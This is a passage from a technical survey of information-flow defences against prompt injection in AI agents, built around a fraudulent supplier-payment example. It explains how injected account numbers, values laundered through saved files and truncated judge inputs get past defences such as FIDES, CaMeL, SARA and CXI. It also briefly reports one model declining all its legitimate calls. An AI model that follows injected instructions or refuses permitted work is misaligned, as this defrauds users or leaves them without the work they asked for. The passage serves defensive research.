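Kenneth Biba applied similar reasoning to integrity in 1977. His rule, as summarised in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), is that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs. The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data can't enter a place that requires T. Combining the two labels gives U (T ⊔ U = U), so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Biba also described a variant in which a program may read untrusted data but drops to the lower integrity level once it does.

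Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov added owners to labels in 1997. Each owner of a piece of data lists who may read it, and only people on every owner's list can do so. An owner can add readers only to its own list. If the finance department and Harlow Paper both owned the account number, the department could add warehouse staff to its list, but the staff couldn't read the number until Harlow Paper added them too. The agent systems below use simpler labels, which don't record who may relax a restriction.

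### Labelling the payment record by hand

In the Harlow Paper payment, the employee, the supplier register, the purchase order and the approver are trusted. The invoice and the email come from outside, so both start with the label U. The last column of the table uses a more detailed label, which lists every source that may have influenced a value. The join of two such sets of sources is their union.

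| Field | Computed from | Two-level label | Set of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The employee's choice | T | {employee} |
| Bank account | The register entry | T | {register} |
| Amount | The invoice, within the purchase order's limit | U ⊔ T = U | {invoice, order} |
| Due date | The invoice date and the register's payment terms | U ⊔ T = U | {invoice, register} |
| Approval state | The approver's decision | T | {approver} |
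| Explanatory note | The request, register, invoice and email | U | {employee, register, invoice, email} |

A host that required T for every protected field would block the amount and the due date, although the company's rule lets the invoice contribute to both. Marking invoices as trusted would fix that, but then an account number printed on an invoice would count as trusted too. The host also can't detect from the two-level label that the email's request for payment by Friday has moved the due date forward, because the label was already U. It can detect the change in the set of sources, which grows from {invoice, register} to {invoice, register, email}.

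This set is close to D(v), the sources that determined a value, so the host can compare it with the permitted set S(f). But a strict label records every influence. The host used the employee's request to choose which supplier and invoice to look up, so the employee belongs in nearly every set in the table. The host therefore still needs Santos-Grueiro's distinction between influencing the choice of a value and authorising the value itself.

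### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, uses these labels in an agent. Tools usually return structured data, such as an email with a sender, a date, a subject and a body. FIDES can attach a label to any node of that structure, and the label covers everything beneath it. It can therefore label an email's date as trusted and its body as untrusted.

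The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far in the task, has a label too. It starts as trusted, because FIDES trusts the user's request and the developer's instructions. If the model read the email's body, the context would become untrusted for the rest of the task, much as a program falls to a lower level in Biba's variant. FIDES avoids this by putting the body in a variable. The payment might then go as follows:

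1. The agent opens the email. FIDES stores the untrusted body in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#read_email_0.body`.
2. The agent looks up Harlow Paper in the register. The entry is trusted, so the model can read it.
3. The agent asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the email. FIDES puts the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The agent calls the payment tool with the account number from the register and the name of the summary variable as the note.
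5. The host replaces the name with the summary, checks the label on each argument, and runs the tool.

The account number is trusted and the note is untrusted, even though both are in the same call. If the model put the email's variable in the account field, the host could detect the untrusted label and block the payment. The model may also request to read a variable directly, but reading it lowers the label of the model's context and limits what the model can do next.

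Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an attack that exploits knowledge of the available tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Only 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the model sometimes read an untrusted variable and then continued as normal. With policy checks, no injections succeeded against either agent.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

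| Application | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Using variables restored much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. The travel policies already let many tools run in an untrusted context, so variables only gave GPT-4o more chances to confuse one with another. The reasoning model o1 handled variables better and raised the travel figure to 68%.

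Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels in this test covered every place where an attack could appear. Labeling is harder for a company, which has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates planning from reading more sharply. According to Girrens and Wang, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it has seen any outside material. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values, but it can't alter the program. For the payment, the program might be:

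```
entry   = register.lookup("Harlow Paper")
invoice = find_invoice("Harlow Paper", "November")
amount  = quarantined_model("total due", invoice)
pay(entry.account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. No line of this program takes an account number from an email, so nothing in the email can change the account. A false total on the invoice could still change the amount, so the tool needs a policy even though the program is fixed.

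The separation blocks nearly all attacks in tests, but the agent completes fewer tasks and runs more slowly. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 15.8% to 0.1%, while task completion in the absence of attacks fell from 72% to 41%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, completion fell less, from 88% to 72%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 65% to 25%. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL took nearly 13 times as long as an undefended agent on a sample of AgentDojo cases, because it repeatedly generates and runs code. Both sets of figures come from developers of competing defences, who had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own systems.

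Girrens and Wang extend planning before reading to agents that remember earlier tasks. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the agent had saved the number without its label, the number would look like the agent's own data. Their system, SPA, stores the label with the value and shows the planning model only a description of the saved data.

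SPA reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. But turning on its label checks cut AgentDojo task completion from 53% to 29%. Girrens and Wang found that the checks mostly rejected plans that use an outside value in a more trusted action. Many legitimate tasks do this, such as paying the amount on a supplier's invoice, so a strict trusted-or-untrusted rule will block them however well the software tracks sources.

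### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

When a label check blocks a call, the agent may still be able to finish the task if a person can approve the call. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control because they counted every blocked task as failed, but gave full credit to an undefended agent that in practice would ask a person before almost every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed.

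Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds planning to FIDES. The model can see the policy for each tool and the label of its own context. Before it reads an untrusted variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to vouch for the text first. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving each job separately.

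The table gives the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, about half of FIDES's 36.8, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). On WASP, a test of agents that use a web browser, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model and website. However, the WASP tasks only involved commenting or voting on a post, so the agent never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

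These counts assume that people approve every legitimate call and refuse every malicious one. Real reviewers are less reliable, but with fewer requests they should have more time for each. Vouching for an email marks everything in it as trusted, so an employee who vouched for the Harlow Paper email because of its delivery details would also have cleared its account number.

### Why field labels collapse into one

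FIDES can give the account and the note different labels only because the host fetched them separately and the model never read the email. In most agents, however, the model reads the request, the register entry, the invoice and the email together, then writes all six fields in one response.

Suppose the context contains material from sources s₁ to sₙ. Nobody can yet tell reliably which parts of it a model used for a particular word, so the only safe label for any generated field fᵢ is the join of them all:

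ℓ(fᵢ) = ℓ(s₁) ⊔ ℓ(s₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(sₙ)

The right-hand side is the same for every field, so all six fields in the payment record would have the label {employee, register, invoice, email}. The email is outside the permitted set for every protected field, so the host would have to reject all five of them, including an account number that the model had copied correctly from the register. Dividing the response into fields doesn't separate the influences on them. Because every argument has the same label, the host can't use a policy with a separate limit for each argument to distinguish those the email influenced from those it didn't.

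As an agent reads more, every piece of data ends up with the label "everything", which defeats the purpose of tracking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, calls this label explosion.

Even values the model has obviously copied should keep the joint label, because the email could lead the model to copy Harlow Packaging's account from the register. The label is too broad for most values, but here it records the email's influence.

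### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context, as FIDES and CaMeL do, but the model then has to plan around material it can't see. When both used GPT-4o, FIDES completed 24 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks than an ordinary agent, even with the policy checks off. The host can also generate each protected field in a separate model call that includes only permitted sources, though this takes more calls.

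Costa and colleagues describe another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which tries to identify the messages that influenced a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a narrower label because the model didn't see the other messages when writing it. Costa and colleagues report that the quality is comparable, but they left the method out of FIDES for simplicity.

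*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three possible ways to deal with label explosion:

- Replace yes-or-no labels with graded ones, which estimate how much information about each source an output contains.
- Remove or alter an input and measure how the model's choice of actions changes.
- Study the model's internal workings until researchers can describe them as an algorithm, then track information through that algorithm.

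The first and third are still research directions, but the second already exists in a simple form. A defence called AttriGuard replays each proposed call with less influence from outside material and checks whether the agent would still make it. In the tests in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, AttriGuard cut attack success on AgentDojo from 15.8% to 0.5% with GPT-4o-mini. It also added nearly seven model calls per task and reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 72% to 59%.

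Graded labels would help with fields like the explanatory note, where a little outside influence does no harm. They suit the bank account less well because somebody has to choose a threshold, and even 2% influence from the email could be enough to select the wrong supplier. An attacker will also look for cases where the measurement is wrong, so a low average error gives limited reassurance. FIDES grades values more safely, by the maximum amount of information each could carry. A yes-or-no answer taken from an email carries at most one bit, while free text has no such limit.

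Some designers accept a broad label but try to limit which sources it includes. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to the shell, the text interface through which agents run programs. One label covers a command and every program it starts, but it includes only the files and websites that the command actually read. FLOWSH also stores labels with files, so they survive into later sessions. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-style task, but its completion rate was 8 percentage points lower. Using one label per command works well for deciding whether a command may change a file. But if a script read both the register and the email to build a payment record, the whole file would get one untrusted label.

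### Matching values after the model has written them

Some defences work out each value's source after letting the model read everything. *ToolFence*, for example, labels values "user", "tool" or "model" based on word-for-word matches.

A model uses these labels to judge individual calls, and a separate program checks the more routine calls against a plan. Another model writes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. The plan lists the permitted calls and sets a rule for each argument. The rule can require an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require a value that appeared in the output of a named tool, or let the agent choose. The plan also limits how many times the agent may make each call, so an approved payment can't go through twice.

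On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* cut attack success from 21.2% to zero, while task completion fell from 66% to 64%. In a Llama 3.3 70B test that combined poisoned memories with instructions hidden in tool results, removing the rules for arguments raised attack success from 5% to 24%. *ToolFence* was less effective when attackers spread their instructions over many records and steps. With Qwen3-max, 29% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 76% without a defence.

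Word-for-word matching finds where the same characters occur, which is weaker evidence of a value's source than a label carried forward from that source. The Harlow Packaging account matches the register exactly, but an amount such as "100" may appear in several places by chance. The due date of 3 December appears in neither the invoice nor the register, so matching labels it "model" even though it was calculated correctly. PACT, which also relies partly on matching, assigned only 77% of provenance tags correctly on real tools.

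In one set of 285 unauthorised calls, *ToolFence* let five through, all from a single AgentDojo task. The user's request itself gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number appeared to be properly sourced. Better matching would not help, because the false value was in material the system treats as authoritative. A company that accepts account numbers only from its register would have stopped the payment, unless the fraudster had also got into the register.

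### Values that reappear in the history

A value can also come to seem as if it came from a more trusted source than it did. Suppose the Harlow Paper email contains an instruction to pay a new account, and the agent saves the account number in a file of supplier notes. When the agent later reads the file, the number appears in the output of the company's own tool, so a search of recent results would find it in a trusted source.

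SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, keeps a history of calls that it allowed and that succeeded. An argument can normally draw support from either the user's request or this history. Under a rule called No-History-Promotion, however, the history doesn't count if outside text first proposed the value as part of an action. The user's request must then support the value independently. To apply this rule, SARA uses a separate model to check each tool output for text that urges an action, and records the tool, argument and value that the text proposed.

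The rule still lets agents use ordinary data they find, such as an address in a contact list, to complete a task the user requested. If an email contains an instruction to forward a report to that address, SARA links the address to the recipient field of the sending tool, and the user's request has to justify sending the report there.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SARA allowed 0.06% of 3,528 attacks to succeed. Removing the No-History-Promotion rule raised that to 0.65%, from two successful attacks to about 23. The rule therefore stops a small group of attacks with little effect on task completion, although SARA as a whole nearly doubled the text the models had to process. Removing the history itself made SARA so restrictive that the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63% to 53%.

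SARA's main gap is that its full checks start only after it finds text that urges an action. An email that says "our new account number is" followed by the digits might not qualify, so the agent could use the number without a full check. SARA explicitly excludes attacks that work only by supplying false data. It also clears its records at the end of each task, so if the agent saved only the number to a file in one task and read it in a later one, the file might look like ordinary data. SPA and FLOWSH handle this case better because they store the label with the value.

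The rule can also reject a correct value. If a clerk phoned Harlow Paper during the task, confirmed the new account and updated the register, the number would still match the one the email had proposed. The agent would need a way to recognise that the register was now an independent source for that number.

### Can a model judge where a value came from?

When labels and matching fail, developers often ask another model whether an argument looks right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven such judges in October 2026. Five were open-weight language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and two were models that return only a probability. The researchers sorted correct values by how they reached the call. Some were visible in the conversation, and others came from a result the judge could no longer see, a default in the schema, a change of format, or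 an inference.

To compare the judges fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On tasks with several steps and long tool results, the judges accepted correct values from hidden parts of the history 56 to 81 percentage points less often than those from visible parts. In one case, an agent correctly copied a vehicle's ID from a list of rental cars, but all four judges shown in the example rejected it. They saw only the first 1,000 characters of the list, and the ID came later.

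Missing text caused only part of the problem. In a test where nothing was cut, the judges still accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than visible ones, although they could see the default in the schema. They might also be less likely to accept correct values that the agent has to work out, such as a due date.

A controlled test by Ma and colleagues came closer to the problem of the fraudulent email. They placed the correct value in a list with seven wrong ones and measured how often a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. With the correct entry in view, four judges did so 92% to almost 100% of the time. When the researchers moved that entry past the end of the judge's input but left a wrong one visible, the rate fell to 40% to 49%. Against the visible wrong value it was only 27% to 40%, as the judges mostly preferred that value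 because they could see it.

An agent that shortens old tool results could recreate this situation by accident. If the register entry is cut from the judge's input but the email remains, the judge may reject the right account and accept the fraudster's. Giving three of the judges the full history restored their scores to at least 98% in the controlled test, but it didn't help with values that matched nothing in the history.

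Ma and colleagues' remedy, DEREF, has a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value. This model writes down what each argument should be and where that value comes from, and the judge reads this reference alongside the proposal. With the reference, all four judges scored above 98% in the controlled test. On three ordinary benchmarks, DEREF improved every judge by 1 to 22 points.

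The judges also followed bad references. On the two benchmarks whose errors came from real models, replacing the correct value in a reference with a wrong one lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58. A reference-writing model that reads the email could therefore pass the fraudster's number to the judge as the expected answer. Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge. They did not test leading general-purpose models, which may work out hidden or calculated values more reliably. Even a better judge would need a rule for which sources may set the bank account, and a reference written from the whole history doesn't supply one.

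## When may a value from an untrusted source fill a protected field?

The amount in the Harlow Paper payment has to come from the invoice, because the company has no record of what the supplier charged for November. But the amount is a protected field, and anyone could have forged the invoice. If the host kept all outside material out of protected fields, the agent could never pay a bill.

*Trident* (2026) tests how much work such a ban prevents. Nearly all of its 45 tasks leave some decisions to outside material, such as a caterer's email containing an invoice and several requests. With GPT-4.1 and no attacker present, an undefended agent completed about 86% of runs. CaMeL completed 7%, and FIDES completed 4% when nobody could approve the calls it blocked. In 574 of 1,215 runs, CaMeL blocked a call that contained nothing from an attacker, because the call depended on outside data. Trident's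 developers designed the tasks to need such data, so the losses would be smaller across ordinary office work, although some of that work, such as paying an invoice, needs it too.

Trident's own defence accepts some outside values within limits. The caterer's account number must come from the company's vendor records, while the invoice may supply an amount of up to $5,000. With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 61% of runs without an attack. In runs with an attack, it asked a person for approval about once per run.

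A spending cap is one way to check a single outside value. In April 2026, *Causality Laundering* described the general problem as open. Trusted code would have to examine a value and raise only that value's trust level, and a model must not be able to manipulate the check. In July, Santos-Grueiro proposed a detailed solution, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI).

### The field rule

CXI divides sources into four classes and adds a fifth for the fields that need protection.

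| Class | Symbol | Examples in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state | T | The employee's request, supplier register, purchase order and approval system |
| Writable context | W | The invoice and the email, which an outsider could have written |
| Typed release | D | The invoice amount, after trusted code has checked it for the amount field |
| Opaque data | O | A sentence from the invoice, quoted in the explanatory note |
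| Protected field | X | The supplier, bank account, amount, due date and approval state |

The rule for protected fields is:

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Outside text may determine a protected field only through a typed release, a record that trusted code creates after checking one value for one field. The release includes the value's type, its source, the field it may fill, and the code that checked it. A model can suggest a value for release, but the suggestion still belongs to class W. So does a summary of the invoice, because an attacker's text could have influenced its wording.

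Even trusted sources may fill only certain fields. The supplier register may authorise the bank account, but CXI rejects it as a source for the approval state. CXI also rejects any call that contains an unclassified field, just as an empty S(f) admits no value.

### One amount and one approval

Suppose the invoice asks for £1,840 and the purchase order allows up to £2,000. Santos-Grueiro's examples mostly concern software development, but the same steps would work for this payment:

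1. A model reads the invoice and suggests £1,840 as the total.
2. Trusted code converts the figure to 184,000 pence and checks it against the limit in the purchase order.
3. The code creates a release that allows this figure to fill the amount field of this payment.
4. The host produces each protected field separately, using only the sources permitted for that field.
5. The host assembles the fields into a manifest, a standard record of the exact action it is about to take.
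6. A gate checks every field and the authority for the call itself. It then uses up a one-time permission and sends the payment.

Producing the fields separately prevents one label from spreading to every field, as it does when a model reads everything together. With an open-weight model, the host can generate the amount from a fresh prompt that contains only trusted information and releases for that field, with no stored state from reading the email. A company using a hosted model can't inspect or control the model's internal state, so it can have one model read the invoice and return specific facts, then use a separate call to write the field without seeing the invoice. When only one value is possible, as here, ordinary code can copy it without a model.

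The manifest lets the gate detect changes made after the check. If another program raises the amount to £1,940, the manifest's digest, or hash, no longer matches and the gate refuses the payment. CXI also applies its rule to the decision to make a call, so a line on the invoice asking the company to pay again can't authorise a second payment.

If the agent tries to use the same release to fill the approval state, the gate rejects it because the release allows only the amount field as its destination. The gate would also reject the words "approved for payment" printed on the invoice. They have the right form for an approval, but they came from outside and no approver produced them.

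The invoice could still help the host find a real approval. If it quotes a reference number, trusted code can look the number up in the approval system and confirm that a named approver accepted this payment. The code can then allow the reference to fill the approval field, because the authority comes from the approver's record rather than the invoice.

The agent may also quote "approved for payment" in the explanatory note. CXI permits this as opaque data, provided the accounting software only displays the text. The quotation keeps its record of origin. If another agent later reads the note and can act on it, CXI treats the words as outside text again.

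### The schema comparison

Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with two simpler arrangements on 192 cases. In one, the model read outside text and chose the action freely. In the other, a schema restricted the form of its output.

| Outcome | Free choice | Schema only | CXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text determined a protected field | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The call used a malicious endpoint | 100% | 0% | 0% |
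| The host allowed legitimate actions | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| An unauthorised action ran | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The schema prevented calls to malicious endpoints but didn't change who determined the protected fields. Santos-Grueiro doesn't say whether live models or fixed scripts produced these results. Because every figure is 0% or 100%, the comparison is better evidence of what each arrangement permits than of how often a model would make the mistake.

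### Unauthorised proposals

Other tests measured what models propose before the gate intervenes. The models chose between two neutrally labelled actions, one authorised and one that took a protected value directly from outside text. Open-weight models chose the unauthorised action in 196 of 300 attack cases. When the prompt explained the policy for each field, the number fell to 67. Hosted models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose it in 85 of 400 cases without the policy and in none with it.

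| Test | Live models? | Unauthorised proposals or attempts | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two actions, open-weight models | Yes | 196 of 300, or 67 with the policy prompt | None ran |
| Choice between two actions, hosted models | Yes, from saved responses | 85 of 400, or none with the policy prompt | None ran |
| 240 actions written from scratch | Yes, open-weight | 45 involving fields and 16 involving the call itself | None ran |
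| 60 constructed actions | No, deterministic | 40 involving fields | None ran |
| 10 fault cases for the one-time permission | No, deterministic | 29 attempts to use it, some legitimate | 19 rejected and no duplicate actions |

The policy prompt is useful, but the open-weight models still made an unauthorised choice in 22% of attack cases. The hosted models' perfect score came from one set of saved responses, and those models are no longer the newest. A company could use the prompt to reduce blocked calls and rely on the gate for enforcement.

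There were no unauthorised actions, partly because the gate applied the same policy that defined which actions were unauthorised. It is harder to predict how much legitimate work will still get done. Among the 240 actions written from scratch, 60 legitimate ones ran, but OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b declined to make a call in all 20 of its legitimate cases.

Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 live AgentDojo episodes, of which 199 completed the task safely. No unauthorised field, effect or call passed the gate in the protected episodes. The 28% completion rate combines six test conditions, so it doesn't show how much CXI reduced completion.

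A further comparison tested incomplete versions of the defence. A check on the source and role of each argument, similar to PACT's, rejected 12 of 20 attacks and allowed all six legitimate actions. CXI rejected all 20 attacks and allowed the same six actions. The eight attacks that only CXI rejected targeted matters such as whether the call should happen at all. Santos-Grueiro built the check as an approximation of PACT, so the result doesn't show how PACT itself would perform.

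### The policy audit

CXI needs someone to classify every field and write the code that checks releases. Santos-Grueiro audited these policies for 24 endpoints, the places where tool calls take effect. The policies covered 149 fields, 85 of them classed as protected, and 19 payloads, such as code, that need a check on what they would do when run.

The initial audit produced 18 findings, nine of high severity and nine of medium. Some policies accepted an approval written in ordinary language. Others created a release without limiting where it could go, or let a supposedly harmless text field feed into later actions. By the end of the audit, none of these findings still prevented the policies' use.

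That is three initial problems for every four endpoints in a project built around these rules. A finance department writing its first policy can expect to make similar mistakes. The gate can't catch them, because it enforces a release with too many destinations as consistently as a correct one.

### Binding the release to an exact value

A value may pass through several programs between the check and the payment. For example, a gateway might approve the amount, and another program might then rewrite the call in the bank's format. The host must check that the amount in the final call is still the one the trusted code approved.

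Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, attach provenance to both a place in the document and the exact value found there. A claim has three parts:

(path, source, H(value))

For a payment, the path might be `/action/parameters/amount_cents`. The source is the invoice's identifier, and H(value) is a digest of the amount. Software follows the path, calculates the digest of the value there, and compares it with the digest in the claim. If a program has changed £1,840 to £1,940, the digests differ even though both amounts are below the £2,000 limit. Including the path also stops someone from using the claim to justify the same number in a different field.

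A release also specifies the user, agent, task, tool, operation and expiry time, and a test the value must pass. One example accepts an invoice amount from $0.01 to $200. The wider permission for the task allows up to $10,000, so a figure from an outside document has a tighter limit than the task as a whole. Without the digest, someone with a release for $100 could use it for $190, since both amounts pass the test.

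Some changes are legitimate, such as replacing the name "Harlow Paper" in a payment with an account number, which changes the payment's digest. *CONTINUITY* requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the old value to the new one. The program that rewrites the call can't create this statement, so it can't substitute an attacker's account. But if the directory contains the wrong account, the signed statement will contain it too.

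An outside value without a release isn't always an attack, so Zheng and Yang send these cases to a person. They reject calls with invalid signatures or changed values outright. In the payment example, a person could review an invoice slightly above the purchase order's limit and decide whether to authorise the extra amount.

The researchers tested 2,560 attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four types of work, and none caused a harmful action. All 300 legitimate tasks that used released outside values succeeded, and all 200 ambiguous tasks without a release went to a person. When they checked the policy at the gateway and fixed the action just before execution, but didn't check the changes made in between, 65.6% of attacks succeeded.

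All these tests were deterministic, and none used a language model. The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and inserted the harmful actions themselves. The checks worked on the faults the researchers designed, but the tests didn't measure how often attacks would succeed in a real office. Checking was fast, taking a median of 4.2 milliseconds.

### Trusted values the user did not authorise

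A trusted source can still supply the wrong value, as in Ameur and colleagues' example of the summary addressed to the legal team instead of "my manager". Neither a provenance claim nor a digest would reveal that mistake.

Ameur and colleagues' November 2026 system, IntentFlow, adds a test of what the user wanted. For an argument a with value v, it requires both conditions below:

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

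I is an intent contract, which lists the actions and values the user authorised, and P is the policy on sources. GPT-4o-mini can draft the contract from the user's request. Code then puts dates, names and other values into a standard form. A manually maintained directory links phrases such as "my manager" to specific addresses.

The directory matters because users rarely type every value in full. A simpler defence, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, stopped every attack in the researchers' test of 50 wrong values from trusted sources. But it also blocked 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because users had referred to people or online services by familiar names. IntentFlow avoided those false blocks by looking up the names in the directory.

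It worked less well when it couldn't match an online service to its directory. In a separate test, it allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. Asking the user about unresolved cases raised this to 28, but the researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly.

Checking the user's intent also helped with ordinary prompt injection. Of the 200 attacks in the main set, 101 got past a check on provenance alone, 74 got past a check on intent alone, and 24 got past IntentFlow. The 74 included attacks on email attachments and database queries.

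Ameur and colleagues supplied correct intent contracts and argument roles for these comparisons. In practice, attacks could succeed more often, because IntentFlow missed 25.9% of the arguments that needed strict protection when it inferred the roles itself. The researchers haven't tested the complete system with both inferred roles and contracts drawn from live requests.

The researchers ran one test with a live planning model, GPT-4o-mini. The model proposed the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. IntentFlow also allowed 48 of 50 legitimate email requests. The researchers again supplied the correct intent and also marked which documents contained attacks.

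Intent can't determine the amount on the Harlow Paper invoice either, because the employee asked the agent to pay the bill without naming a figure. IntentFlow would reject £1,840 if it gave the amount strict protection, since the figure appears in neither the request nor the contract, but it could accept any figure in the document if it treated the amount as ordinary content. The employee's intent can identify the supplier and the invoice, but the amount still needs a release.

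### Is the validator strict enough?

The protection a release gives depends on the validator, the code that checks the value. Researchers have proposed very different checks for the same kind of payment. In one example from *Environment Steering* (2026), the recipient's account number must appear in a bill the agent has read. This check would stop a model from inventing an account number, but an attacker could still supply one in a forged bill.

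*TraceGrant* (2026) accepts the recipient and amount from an invoice that the system has already admitted as evidence. In its test, an instruction hidden in the file called for the money to go to a different account. TraceGrant rejected that payment because the new recipient and amount lacked the required proof. This separates an invoice's legitimate details from an added instruction, but it depends on someone having chosen the right invoice to admit.

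*NOMOS* (2026) checks the recipient against information from outside the bill. The user must have named the recipient, or the account's transaction history must already include them. This would block a payment to the fraudster's new account, but it would also block a genuine first payment to a new supplier unless the user named that supplier. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly uses a list of values from earlier legitimate actions, but only for arguments that change slowly, such as recipients and accounts. A list of past amounts would be little use for invoices that differ every month.

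CXI could enforce any of these checks. Santos-Grueiro leaves open whether a given check is strict enough, because the answer depends on the document and the harm a wrong value could cause. Harlow Paper already gets the bank account from the register, so it has no reason to release an account number from an invoice.

A limit on the amount also needs to cover repeated payments. Three invoices for £1,900 would each pass a £2,000 cap but together cost £5,700. Trident's policies can therefore limit the number of calls and compare a call with earlier ones. In the caterer example, the rule permits one payment, and any further payment needs the user's approval.

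### Is the released value true?

A forged invoice for £1,990 could pass every check described so far. The amount is in the right format and below £2,000, and the digest remains correct until it reaches the bank. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their system can preserve and enforce a false conclusion if a trusted validator accepts it.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes a stricter way to accept outside values. One component works out what the value should be without seeing the outside version, and ordinary code then compares the two. An attacker who changes the outside value can make the comparison fail, but can't get a value of their choice accepted.

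For an order of paper, the company could calculate the expected amount from the warehouse record and the agreed price. If the warehouse received 36 boxes and the agreed price is £46 each, the expected total is £1,656. An invoice for £1,840, the price of 40 boxes, would fail this check even though it is below the purchase order's limit. The check is stronger than a limit alone, which would let the supplier choose any amount up to the limit.

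Seip and colleagues tested their approach on 78 tasks in which an attacker replaced a correct value with a plausible one of the same type. With Qwen3.8-27B, an unprotected agent accepted the attacker's value at least once in three attempts on 44% of tasks. The protected agent never did, and it completed 51% of runs, compared with 53% without protection. The attacks can also work on stronger models. In ten difficult tests drawn from several sets, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impersonator.

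Task completion fell more on tasks without attacks, dropping from 58% to 31% with Qwen3.8-27B in a sample of 36 general computer tasks. Several tasks depended on outside information that the agent could not independently check. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition when the only information about that condition is in the seller's description.

A company can't always calculate an invoice amount from its own records. If a plumber repairs a burst pipe overnight, for example, there may be no purchase order, agreed price or delivery record. A validator can confirm that the charge is below a limit, but someone who knows what work the plumber did has to judge whether the amount is right.

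## Does per-value authority work for free-text reports?

Each entry in a payment record has its own field, so the host can determine which rule applies to it. A sentence in a report can contain several decisions, and most of them have no field. Rivera's suitability record avoids this problem because it has no model-written prose, but many reports have to include some.

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent how reliably Harlow Paper has been delivering. The warehouse record shows 6 late deliveries out of 40 last year and 9 out of 60 this year. The agent writes, "Harlow Paper's late deliveries rose from 6 to 9, which shows that the supplier is becoming unreliable." Both numbers come from the warehouse record, which is the authorised source, and code could have copied them perfectly. But the model alone decided that the supplier was becoming unreliable, when the company had ordered more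 often and 15% of deliveries were late in both years.

### The parts of a claim that need an owner

That sentence makes at least five decisions besides its numbers.

| Part of the claim | In the Harlow Paper sentence | Who or what could determine it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Late deliveries, when prices or missing boxes were also possible | The finance manager, who asked the question |
| Direction | "Rose" | A calculation, using a measure the manager has chosen |
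| Scope | The supplier as a whole | The warehouse record, which covers only deliveries to this company |
| Strength | "Shows" and "is becoming unreliable" | Someone who can judge what two years of deliveries can support |
| Omission | The totals of 40 and 60 deliveries | A rule that a count must appear with its total |

Language models make mistakes with all of these. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a comparison by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that models tend to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise when summarising research. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that chatbots may describe findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept.

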